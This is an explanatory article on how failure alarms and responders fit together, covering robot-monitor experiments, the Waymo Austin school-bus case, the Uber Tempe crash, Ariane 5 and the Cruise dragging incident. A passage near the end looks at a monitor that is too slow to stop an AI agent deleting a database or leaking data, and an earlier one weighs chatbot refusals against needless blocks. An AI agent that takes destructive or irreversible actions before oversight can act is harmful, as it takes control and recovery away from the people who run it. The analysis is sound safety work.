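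The difference between the two values did worse than the value of a handover alone because the responder can also quit. The difference is enough to choose between continuing and handing over, but not to tell whether quitting is better than both. If continuing is worth −1 and a handover −0.5, the difference is 0.5 and the best response is to quit. If continuing is worth 0.2 and a handover 0.7, the difference is again 0.5, but the best response is to hand over. A signal that is sufficient for one set of responses can therefore become insufficient when another response is added.

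Changing the responder can also change which signal works best. In a smaller set of experiments, the expert took only two steps and then stopped. The predicted value of a handover now led to higher regret (0.316) than the plain failure prediction (0.232), and the pair of numbers led to the lowest (0.106). Each figure comes from six small experiments, so they are noisy, but a team that weakens or replaces its responder should at least retest what its detector sends.

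The expert planner is an unusually good responder, so Zhang and colleagues also tested 300 unseen tasks with GPT-5.4 taking over. Using the failure score to decide when to hand over led to handovers on 48% of tasks and success on 37%. A controller that read the 26 facts directly, and was trained on the outcomes of each response, handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%. The success rate was 40% when every task was handed over and 24% when none were.

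The controller did better than the failure score, but only slightly better than quitting every task at the first opportunity. When a failure was penalized as much as a success was rewarded, the controller averaged 0.020 per task, compared with −0.146 for the failure score and −0.010 for quitting. The test can't separate the benefit of better handovers from the benefit of quitting hopeless tasks sooner.

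### When a failure score is enough

The gains were much smaller on two reasoning benchmarks. Training on the outcomes of each response cut regret only from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotPotQA, where the difference could be due to chance. On both benchmarks, the response was to have the same model work out its answer again. When that rarely helps, knowing where it would help adds little benefit.

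A failure score can also be sufficient for the opposite reason, that the response always works. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs 0.5, and for a cost of 0.1 a check always produces the correct answer. Checking is then worth 0.9 every time. If $z$ is the chance that the current answer is wrong, keeping it is worth

$$(1-z) - 0.5z = 1 - 1.5z$$

so the responder should check whenever $z$ exceeds 1/15, or about 6.7%. Nothing else about the situation matters.

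Many chatbot safeguards are close to this second case. Blocking a reply reliably stops it, so a blocking rule needs little more than the chance of harm, as long as the possible harms are about equally serious and a needless block is about equally bad for every user. These conditions can easily fail. A nurse and a bored teenager who ask about a lethal dose might get the same score, but refusing the nurse could do more damage. If the possible responses include an account review or a call to the police, the responder also needs information about what kind of harm is likely and whether anyone can still prevent it.

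### How remote assistance works

Driverless cars are one case where people have to act on very short messages. When the software in a Waymo taxi meets an ambiguous situation, it can send a request to a remote worker, whom the company calls an agent. Agents give information or suggest a path, but they do not steer. They don't watch the cars continuously, and the software can use or reject what they send, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The requests are often multiple-choice questions, the company said in a statement quoted in The Autopian's *A Lot Of The Reactions To Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention*.

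Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about this work in February 2026, and their replies are in a single file on his website. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote on behalf of the trucking company Aurora that a truck that gets no reply carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote in the company's letter in the same file that agents answer requests within seconds on average. The car usually resolves the question itself before anyone replies. After answering, the agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, which may come from a different car.

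Other companies give their remote staff more context or more power. Remote staff at Zoox can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see its planned next move. Staff at May Mobility approve or suggest driving choices from those the vehicle has proposed. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

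### The Austin school bus

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on a two-way street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, which obliges drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what followed, partly from video. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order changes.)

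Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

These findings are preliminary. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published them in March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and warned against guessing at the root cause before then. The board has since begun looking into another Austin case, from March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

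A software fault, rather than a remote worker's mistake, may explain at least some of the incidents. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for school buses were moving off too early. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and moved it out of the way. Waymo finished installing the fix on November 17, two months before the January case.

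The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), doubts that the fix was adequate. In November 2026 it opened a query into 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents it listed came after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo responds that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). So the January case is evidence of how a wrong answer can pass through remote assistance, but it doesn't show that wrong answers caused the other incidents.

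The agent made a mistake, because the bus did have active signals. So this case isn't purely an interface failure either, but the interface matters because one wrong word was apparently enough to move the car.

### What the question left out

The agent's "No" answered a two-part question without showing which part was in dispute. It could have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. If it meant the first, the car's software should have noticed a disagreement about a large yellow object directly in view. If it meant the second, the disagreement was about flashing lights and stop arms, which could be hard to make out on a screen.

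The wording also allowed only a yes or no, so an agent with a poor view could not express doubt unless the screen offered another option that the NTSB does not mention. The question was about a fact, and the prompt didn't include what the car would do with the answer. A mistaken "yes" would have briefly delayed an empty car, but the mistaken "no" sent it past children boarding a bus. An agent who knew these consequences might have looked for longer.

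Markey's office said a slow connection may have given the agent outdated information. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and the bus had been stopped long enough for four cars to pass. But the NTSB has not published what the agent saw.

Whether the car should have accepted the answer is a separate question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its own sensors put the chance of active signals at 90%, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time, whichever answer is right. After a "no", the chance of active signals is

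$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 16\%$$

If wrongly passing the bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever the chance that passing is wrong is above about 1%. It should therefore have waited, even though the agent was probably right. With these numbers, a "no" justifies driving on only if the car's own earlier estimate of that chance was below about 33%.

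One reasonable objection is that a car asks for help because its own judgement is unreliable, so there is no point in asking if it overrules every answer that contradicts its sensors. Instead of obeying or overruling the answer, the software could treat the disagreement as a new alarm, put the question to a second agent, and keep the car where it is in the meantime. Waiting does little harm behind a school bus, but it would be dangerous on a railway crossing.

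Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes something like this balance, in which the car keeps using its own information alongside the agent's answer. All seven companies assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office concluded that the Austin case casts doubt on this assurance.

The assurance may be sounder for some kinds of advice than for others. Waymo's letter gives the example of a car that delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. The car can use its sensors to check a path for anything it might hit. In Austin the lane ahead was probably clear, so that check would have found no reason to reject the advice. The danger depended on what the flashing lights meant, which was what the car had asked the agent about. The NTSB has not reported how confident the software was. If the software's confidence was low, accepting the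 answer may have been reasonable and the fault lies mostly with the agent.

### The cost of richer messages

Longer messages take longer to read. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles. If an average request took ten seconds, they could handle 420 a minute. If extra detail doubled that time, they could handle 210. That may be enough on a normal day, but not when many cars send requests at once, as they did during a blackout in San Francisco.

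Richer messages are also harder to check. An engineer can test a yes-or-no detector by counting its mistakes, but testing whether an alarm recommends the best response requires knowing how the other responses would have turned out. Zhang and colleagues could find this out by replaying their simulations. Simulating both options from each point, continuing and intervening, took about twice as long as simulating only continuing. In a separate test with four possible responses, a well-chosen quarter of the extra trials kept 92% of the benefit. A carmaker can't replay what happened on a real street with children on it, so it would have to rely on simulated traffic or on judgements about recorded cases.

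Extra detail can make the responder less useful. If the prompt had included the car's own estimate that the signals were on, the agent might have looked harder or might have just agreed. An agent who tends to agree adds little new evidence. The 16% above depends on the agent's mistakes being independent of the car's, so it would be wrong if both relied on the same estimate.

These drawbacks are a reason to choose a message's content carefully, since a better message need not be longer. In the household experiments, one well-chosen number worked almost as well as two. In Austin, the prompt could have read "Are the stop arms out?" with "can't tell" as a third answer, and the car could have waited unless the agent chose "no". This prompt would take about as long to read as the original, but an agent who wanted to be sure might still need a few more seconds to look, and Waymo judges its agents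 on handling time as well as correctness.

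## Whether the response can finish before the harm

Detection, decision and action must all finish before the hazard causes harm. In the Austin school bus case, the remote worker could have taken a few more seconds with little harm, because the car was standing still. In a moving car, the same delay could make a correct answer useless.

Carmakers have exact terms for this time budget, which come from ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. The overall limit is the fault tolerant time interval, which *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) gives as the shortest time from a fault to a hazardous event that could follow from it. Mauser and Wagner (2024), in *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, explain what has to fit inside that limit. The fault detection time interval runs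 from the fault until the system has detected and confirmed it. The fault reaction time interval then runs until the vehicle reaches a safe state. The rule is

$$t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{reaction}} < t_{\text{tolerant}}$$

Suppose a steering fault could push a car out of its lane after 200 milliseconds. If the detector needs 60 milliseconds and switching to a backup controller needs 120, the car has 20 milliseconds to spare. The 200 milliseconds start at the fault, even though the response can't begin until the alarm, and the response must finish before they end. For a car that switches to a fallback, *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) requires every step of the switch to fit within the interval between the fault and the harm.

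*Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which adapts the same intervals to networks of connected devices, measures reaction time from the moment of detection. The time spent choosing a response is therefore part of the reaction time, not a separate interval. If the responder in the steering example spent 50 milliseconds choosing between two backup controllers, the total would rise to 230 milliseconds, 30 over the limit.

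The limit itself can be wrong. Engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* says they usually rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. If the car in the example really leaves its lane after 150 milliseconds, the detector and the backup controller can both meet their deadlines and still be too late. The standard also calls for engineers to divide the interval appropriately but gives very little guidance on how to do so, according to Denomme, Hooson and Winkelman (2019) in *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development*.

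### The last moment to brake

The standard's clock starts with a fault inside the vehicle, but similar arithmetic applies to a hazard outside it. Take a car travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) that needs 0.8 seconds to detect an obstacle and decide to stop, and then brakes at 6 m/s². The distance it needs is

$$15 \times 0.8 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} = 12 + 18.75 = 30.75 \text{ m}$$

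If the obstacle comes into view 31 metres away, the car stops 25 centimetres short of it.

The response succeeds even though it takes 3.3 seconds, including 2.5 seconds of braking, and a car that never slowed down would reach the obstacle in about 2.1 seconds. The car covers less ground as it slows, so these two times can't be compared directly. At speed $v$ and deceleration $a$, the braking distance is $v^2/2a$, which the car would cover in $v/2a$ seconds at its original speed. Here that is 1.25 seconds, so the car must start braking at least 1.25 seconds before it would otherwise hit the obstacle.

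That moment is the car's recoverability horizon, the last moment at which some available response still has a set chance of success. The horizon depends on the response as well as the hazard, just as the switching boundary in a Simplex system depends on the safety controller. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 28.1 metres to stop. That leaves 2.9 metres, or 0.19 seconds, for detection and decision. The detector is as fast as it was in the dry, but that is now much too slow. At 10 m/s, the car would need only 20.5 metres in total on the wet road, so it could stop in time.

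### How separate teams overspend the budget

Suppose one team builds the car's detector and another builds the software that decides whether to brake. The carmaker allows 0.5 seconds for detection and 0.3 seconds for the decision, which adds up to the 0.8 seconds available. The detector team starts timing when an image reaches its software, and the decision team starts when an alarm arrives. If the camera takes 0.1 seconds to deliver the image and the alarm takes another 0.1 seconds to cross the car's internal network, neither team's test includes those 0.2 seconds. The total delay is 1 second, and the car hits the obstacle at about 5.7 m/s, or 13 mph, even though both teams met their specifications.

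These delays grow as more components share the work. Mauser and Wagner note that using one central computer can reduce them but creates a single point of failure, which designers then have to guard against with backup hardware or software.

Both teams also have a reason to wait, because each can cut false alarms by checking that an obstacle is still there 0.2 seconds later. If the detector team checks before raising the alarm and the decision team checks again after receiving it, the second check takes just as long but removes few of the false alarms that the first missed. Together the two checks use half of the 0.8 seconds that the car can spare, although each is short compared with the 2.1 seconds to impact.

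A fixed split wastes time too. If the detector recognises an obvious obstacle in 0.2 seconds, the responder could use the remaining 0.3 seconds to look for a way round it. The responder can do this only if the alarm includes when the obstacle first appeared or how long remains before the car has to brake.

### Writing the deadline into the alarm

A maximum delay can be part of an alarm's formal definition. Bozzano (2017), in *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems*, describes a specification language in which every alarm has a condition to detect and a permitted delay. The delay can be exact (after exactly $n$ steps), bounded (within $n$ steps) or merely finite (eventually). If $\beta$ is the dangerous condition and $A$ is the alarm, the bounded version consists of two rules:

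$$G(\beta \rightarrow F^{\leq n} A) \qquad\qquad G(A \rightarrow O^{\leq n} \beta)$$

$G$ means "at all times", $F^{\leq n}$ means "at some point in the next $n$ steps", and $O^{\leq n}$ means "at some point in the last $n$ steps". The rule on the left requires an alarm within $n$ steps of any danger. The rule on the right forbids an alarm unless there was danger in the last $n$ steps. If the car's software runs ten steps a second and the detector has half a second to raise an alarm, $n$ is 5.

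The finite version is much weaker, since a detector satisfies it even if every alarm comes after the crash. A detection rate has the same flaw if testers count every alarm raised before the end of a run, however late.

A detector with a five-step limit may detect a dangerous condition at step one but not report it until step five. Bozzano's framework therefore has a stricter option, called maximality, which requires the alarm as soon as the observations make the condition certain, leaving the remaining steps for the response.

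Before they build anything, engineers can also check whether a deadline is achievable. If a dangerous situation and a harmless one produce identical sensor readings for six steps, no detector can reliably tell them apart in five. They then need a better sensor or a faster response. For systems that engineers can describe precisely, software can check a proposed detector against the specification or generate a detector that meets it. Projects funded by the European Space Agency evaluated this approach on a case study based on a Mars orbiter.

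Bozzano also reviews a better-grounded way to set the overall limit. A timed failure propagation graph links each fault to its effects and gives the minimum and maximum delay for each link. In a simple graph, the time available is the sum of the minimum delays along the fastest route from a fault to harm.

A neural network that recognises pedestrians fits this framework less well, because it outputs probabilities rather than definite answers. A carmaker could instead require an alarm within half a second in, say, 99.9% of test cases. That would still expose a slow detector, but passing would be little evidence of how the detector performs in situations missing from the tests.

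### The 2018 Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Event |
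| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | She is now an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | She is a bicycle fully in the car's path, the software recognises an emergency, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
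| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Recognising the danger took 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds. Whenever the software reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been and treated her as a new object, which it often predicted would stay still. Uber had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

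The suppression used up another second. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration greater than 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. It then delayed its response for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

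After the one-second delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. But a situation counted as an emergency because braking within those limits could not prevent it, so the software would not brake that hard unless the hazard had eased during the delay, for example because a pedestrian had stepped back. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. In a real emergency, the operator was therefore the only responder likely to prevent a crash.

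The delay alone did not cause this crash. With its limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly braking could build up, the software needed about two seconds' warning to stop short of the woman. It would have needed about 1.4 seconds if it could have braked at the full 7 m/s² from the start. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Braking at once within those limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 30 to 35 mph, by a rough calculation, or to a little over 20 mph with the faster build-up of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash. Earlier recognition would have made the most difference, but the braking rules also prevented much of the speed reduction that was still possible.

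The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash. Uber's system turned it off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. It avoided the collision in 17 variations, where the slower car gave her time to walk clear, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

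Both designs set aside about a second for a person to act. The Volvo system would have sounded a warning at the start of that second and could still have braked effectively at the end of it. Uber's system was silent when the second began, and its alert sounded too late for anyone to respond.

Uber's design relied on the operator noticing the hazard without an alert. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and begin responding. The operator's phone was streaming a video, and she looked down from about six seconds before impact until one second before. The board gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors. The interface was only part of the failure, because the detector misclassified the woman and the operator was not watching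 the road. But the suppression and the late alert both worked as Uber had specified.

Uber later removed the delay, let the software brake hard to reduce an impact, and kept the Volvo system active. It also cut its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph, and reported no increase in false alarms at the lower speed. That result is encouraging but doesn't show that Uber could have safely removed the delay at 45 mph. To stop in time, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² must start braking about 0.8 seconds before impact at 25 mph, compared with 1.4 seconds at 45 mph, so at the lower speed its software has more time to confirm that a hazard is real.

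### Measuring the horizon by trying again

There is no simple physics formula for the last moment to rescue a robot that has a loose grip on a block, as there is for a car's braking distance. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured that moment by experiment in RESCUE. They used two models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, that turn camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. The simulated tasks came from the LIBERO-Spatial benchmark and from LIBERO-Plus, a version with added disturbances.

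The software saved the complete state of the simulator and the model every eight or ten steps. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored 10,083 of these checkpoints and tried two responses from each. The robot either continued as before or followed a fixed recovery script, in which it paused, lowered and released any held object, drew back, and let the model try again. Each restart included small random disturbances and had only the steps left from the original 220-step limit. The experiment produced 128,340 simulated branches from 1,562 original runs.

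If $Q(s_t,a)$ is the estimated chance that response $a$ succeeds from the state at step $t$, the recoverability horizon is

$$H = \max\{\,t : \max_a Q(s_t,a) \geq 0.5\,\}$$

This is the latest checkpoint from which at least one response has a 50% chance of success. Most checkpoints had only four branches per response, so the estimates were deliberately conservative so that a few lucky runs would not count as proof that a failure was recoverable.

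OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on LIBERO-Plus. In only 14 of these failures did continuing from at least one saved checkpoint meet the 50% standard. Adding the recovery script as a second option raised the number to 34. In the other 32, neither response met the standard at any saved checkpoint, so even a perfect detector could not have made either one likely to succeed.

The horizon was also early, at a median of step 44 of 220 when the response was to continue. It typically came seven steps after the robot first tried to grasp the object and, in runs where the robot later dropped it, 34 steps before the drop. A detector that triggers only when something is visibly wrong, such as a falling block, would usually be too late for this response. In the 13 failures with a horizon for both responses, using the script instead of continuing moved the horizon later by a median of 40 steps. Improving the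 response can therefore add as much time as making the detector much faster.

The script did not help π0.5. Continuing and the script could each rescue 25 of its 55 failures, but the median horizon was step 90 for continuing and step 70 for the script. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues deliberately weakened OpenVLA-OFT, the script rescued fewer runs than continuing did. So a horizon measured for one robot and one response may be badly wrong for a different robot or response.

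Whether a response is too late also depends on how the deadline is set. In a side experiment, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues gave π0.5 a new time allowance after each restart. Among the 27 failures that had a horizon under both time limits, the horizon typically moved 30 steps later.

### What a late alarm is worth

An alarm after the horizon can still save time by ending a hopeless run, which makes it useful if a robot can stop, reset and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms this saving can pay for. With $h$ as the detection rate and $p$ as the failure prevalence, the break-even false-alarm rate is

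$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{h\,c\,(T_f-t_d)}{1+c\,(t_{fa}-\bar{T}_s)+C_{\text{never}}}$$

The values below are for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, with a monitor that measures the time since the robot's hand last moved noticeably.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $p$ | Share of runs that fail | 13.72% |
| $h$ | Share of failing runs with an alarm | 87.9% |
| $T_f$ | Length of a failing run | 220 steps |
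| $t_d$ | Average alarm time in failing runs | step 133 |
| $t_{fa}$ | Average time of a false alarm | step 61.9 |
| $\bar{T}_s$ | Average natural length of the sound runs it stops | 116 steps |
| $c$ | Cost of one step, in resets | 0.1/97, or about 0.00103 |
| $C_{\text{never}}$ | Average cost of completing a task without intervening, in resets | 0.2972 |

Stopping a failing run at step 133 saves 87 steps, worth about 0.09 resets. A false alarm costs about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to reset and start again on a task it was about to complete. One false alarm therefore cancels the benefit of about 14 correct ones. Inserting the values gives

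$$f^* = 0.159 \times \frac{0.879 \times 0.00103 \times 87}{1.241} \approx 1.01\%$$

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%. In 1,000 runs, it would stop about 121 failing runs, avoiding 11 resets, but it would also stop 63 sound runs, adding 78. The net increase is 67 resets, or 0.08 for each of the 800 tasks completed. For π0.5, the break-even false-alarm rate was 0.45%, and the actual rate was 7.04%.

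Late alarms account for much of the problem. If the monitor caught the same share of failures at the first step, the break-even rate would be about 2.6%. That is still well below 7.25%, so this monitor needs fewer false alarms as well as earlier correct ones.

Standard tests did not reveal the loss. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues evaluated 15 combinations of monitors and sets of runs, using five common kinds of measure. Three were versions of AUROC, one combined accuracy with timing, and one counted how many alarms came before the horizon. Of the 75 results, 61 were favourable to the monitors. But when judged by decision value, meaning whether acting on the alarms made completing a task cheaper than never intervening, the monitors did well in none of the 15 combinations, whereas even on the horizon measure they had done well in 11. Alarms that come early enough to act on may still not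 be worth acting on if too many others are false.

These tallies are less decisive than they look because the measures and sets of runs overlap. The standard scores were also inflated, because all 262 failures in the study were timeouts at step 220, so a detector that only counted steps achieved a perfect AUROC of 1. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues removed this clue, the AUROC of the monitor in the table fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

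Late alarms do not necessarily mean the detector is bad. Among failures with both an alarm and a horizon, every real monitor raised more than half its alarms after the horizon when the response was to continue. But random alarms also came after the horizon in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, because the horizon was so early. A fair test compares a detector's timing with that of random alarms on the same runs.

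All the experiments were simulated, so a failed run wasted only time. A real arm might damage something, which would make stopping it more valuable. At its actual false-alarm rate, the monitor would break even if each correct stop saved about 0.64 resets instead of 0.09, so preventing even modest damage could justify using it. But it could prevent only damage that happened after the alarm, which came at step 133 on average. The calculation also assumes that the time for a typical successful run is worth a tenth of a reset. Raising that to half a reset reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

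The break-even rates apply only to these robots and prices. The better reason to use the method is that it measures the detector and response together and, when the response is stopping or resetting, requires only ordinary records of past runs.

### When harm takes only one step

An AI agent working on a computer can leave a responder no time to act. Suppose it deletes a customer database with a command that takes 50 milliseconds, while the monitor needs three seconds to judge each command. No responder can prevent the deletion if the command runs before the monitor has finished.

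The developer could hold every command until the monitor approves it, which OpenAI does not do for Astra. If each approval takes three seconds, this would add 20 minutes for an agent that issues 400 commands. If only ten of those commands could do lasting damage, holding just those would add 30 seconds, provided the software can reliably identify them.

Another option is a response that still works after the command has run. If the company keeps backups for 30 days, it can restore a deleted database from them, so it has weeks to respond instead of milliseconds. Backups don't help if the agent instead sends the database to a stranger, because the company can't undo the leak. The same three-second monitor could therefore be fast enough for deletions but too slow for leaks.

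## When detector and responder assume different things

A response can finish in time and still do harm if it depends on something the alarm doesn't establish. Suppose a smoke detector in a restaurant kitchen sets off a sprinkler. The detector shows only that there is smoke, but water helps only with certain fires and makes burning oil worse. The two devices together could therefore spread a fire even if each had passed every test its maker ran.

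Engineers can look for gaps like this with assume-guarantee contracts. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) describes these as specifications of what a component needs from its surroundings and what it must do itself. A component satisfies a contract $(A, G)$ if the guarantee $G$ is true whenever the assumption $A$ is, so the contract requires nothing of the component when $A$ is false.

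Let $G_D$ be what a detector guarantees when it raises an alarm, and $A_R$ what the responder assumes when it acts. The pair is sound only if

$$G_D \Rightarrow A_R$$

In the kitchen, $G_D$ is "there is smoke" and $A_R$ is "there is a fire that water can put out", so the implication fails. The responder's own guarantee, $G_R$, must also imply the outcome that the system's owner wants, $S$:

$$G_R \Rightarrow S$$

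A sprinkler in an archive might put out a fire exactly as its maker promised and ruin every document the owner wanted to save.

Few real detectors can guarantee anything, so for a classifier the implication becomes probabilistic. Given an alarm, $A_R$ must be likely enough to justify the response. $A_R$ can be much less likely to hold than the alarm is to be correct. If 95% of kitchen alarms come from real fires, but 30% of those fires are burning oil, the sprinkler's assumption holds after only 66.5% of alarms.

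The mistaken assumption can be about what caused the fault, what state the world is in, or which state is safe. Each kind of mistake has a well-documented case.

### Ariane 5 and the identical backup

On June 4, 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the rocket's two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement for the main computer that steered the engine nozzles. One unit was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup with identical hardware and software. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the backup.

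A value called the horizontal bias grew too large for the software to convert from one number format to another. This caused an exception, an error that interrupts normal processing. The specification required a unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, storing a record of it and shutting down its processor. Both units ran the same software on the same flight, so both hit the same error. The backup stopped first, and the active unit stopped almost immediately afterwards. Neither could restart, because a unit can't easily work out the rocket's orientation again in mid-flight.

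The detector correctly identified an exception. The response relied on a false assumption that an exception meant the unit's hardware had broken and the other unit was sound. The board attributed this assumption to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. Shutting down is a sensible response to those failures, because a broken unit may send bad data and the other unit is very unlikely to break at the same time.

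Suppose each unit's hardware has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, independently of the other's. Both then fail on one flight in a million. But if the software they share has a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving a value it can't process, both units stop together on one flight in 1,000. The backup makes a total loss from hardware faults a thousand times rarer but doesn't reduce the risk from the software fault.

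The failed calculation caused two healthy units to shut down, though it served no purpose in flight. It belonged to software that aligned the units before launch. On the earlier Ariane 4, this software kept running briefly after lift-off so that controllers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but still used the old software.

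A different response would have worked without anyone diagnosing the cause. The inquiry board suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates. Another option would be to let a unit shut down only while the other is still running. The main computer could still switch to the sound unit after a hardware fault, and one unit would keep running after a shared software error. The last running unit might be broken and send bad data, but shutting it down would probably lose the rocket anyway.

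This was almost entirely an interface failure. The board found that the units' supplier had only followed its specification, which did not include the path Ariane 5 would fly.

### Why the Cruise car pulled over

On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It stayed still for less than a tenth of a second, then pulled forward about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, with the pedestrian underneath.

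Most of the technical evidence comes from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) released Exponent's analysis, heavily redacted, as an appendix to a law firm's report. The legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors, which owned most of Cruise. The account of why the car moved is still fairly credible, because Exponent blamed Cruise's own software and its findings match what Cruise told its regulator.

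Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that one subsystem both detected collisions and chose the response. The choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stop and stay where it was.

The subsystem correctly detected a collision. To locate the impact, the software used the object's tracked position from just before it, which came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. According to Exponent, the lidar's view of the pedestrian was mostly blocked by then, and it detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, in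 which the car looks for a place to stop in the outermost lane.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this response should not have moved it. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not classify the position as a valid place to stop. The car would not have pulled over if either mistake had been avoided.

The software got the pedestrian's position wrong. The last part of her it had tracked was beside the car, so it responded as if nobody was in front of the car or under it. Better recognition of pedestrians would not have changed this response. The software had lost track of what the object was, but after a collision it treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person.

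Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. In reply, Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, stresses functional insufficiencies, meaning parts that work as built but are not good enough for the situation. Whether the crash counts as an interface failure depends on the specification, which is not public. The detector failed if the specification required the subsystem to locate every impact correctly, but each part met the specification if it required only a location based on the latest tracking data.

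The car's left rear wheel was on the pedestrian's leg and turned at a different speed from the others, which triggered a stop about 5.8 seconds after the impact. The law firm's report, quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (2024), says that a diagnostic had indicated a failed wheel-speed sensor, and that without the stop the car could have moved as much as 100 feet. The diagnosis was wrong, but stopping is a good response to both a broken sensor and a trapped person, whereas shutting down on Ariane 5 was a good response to only one of the possible causes.

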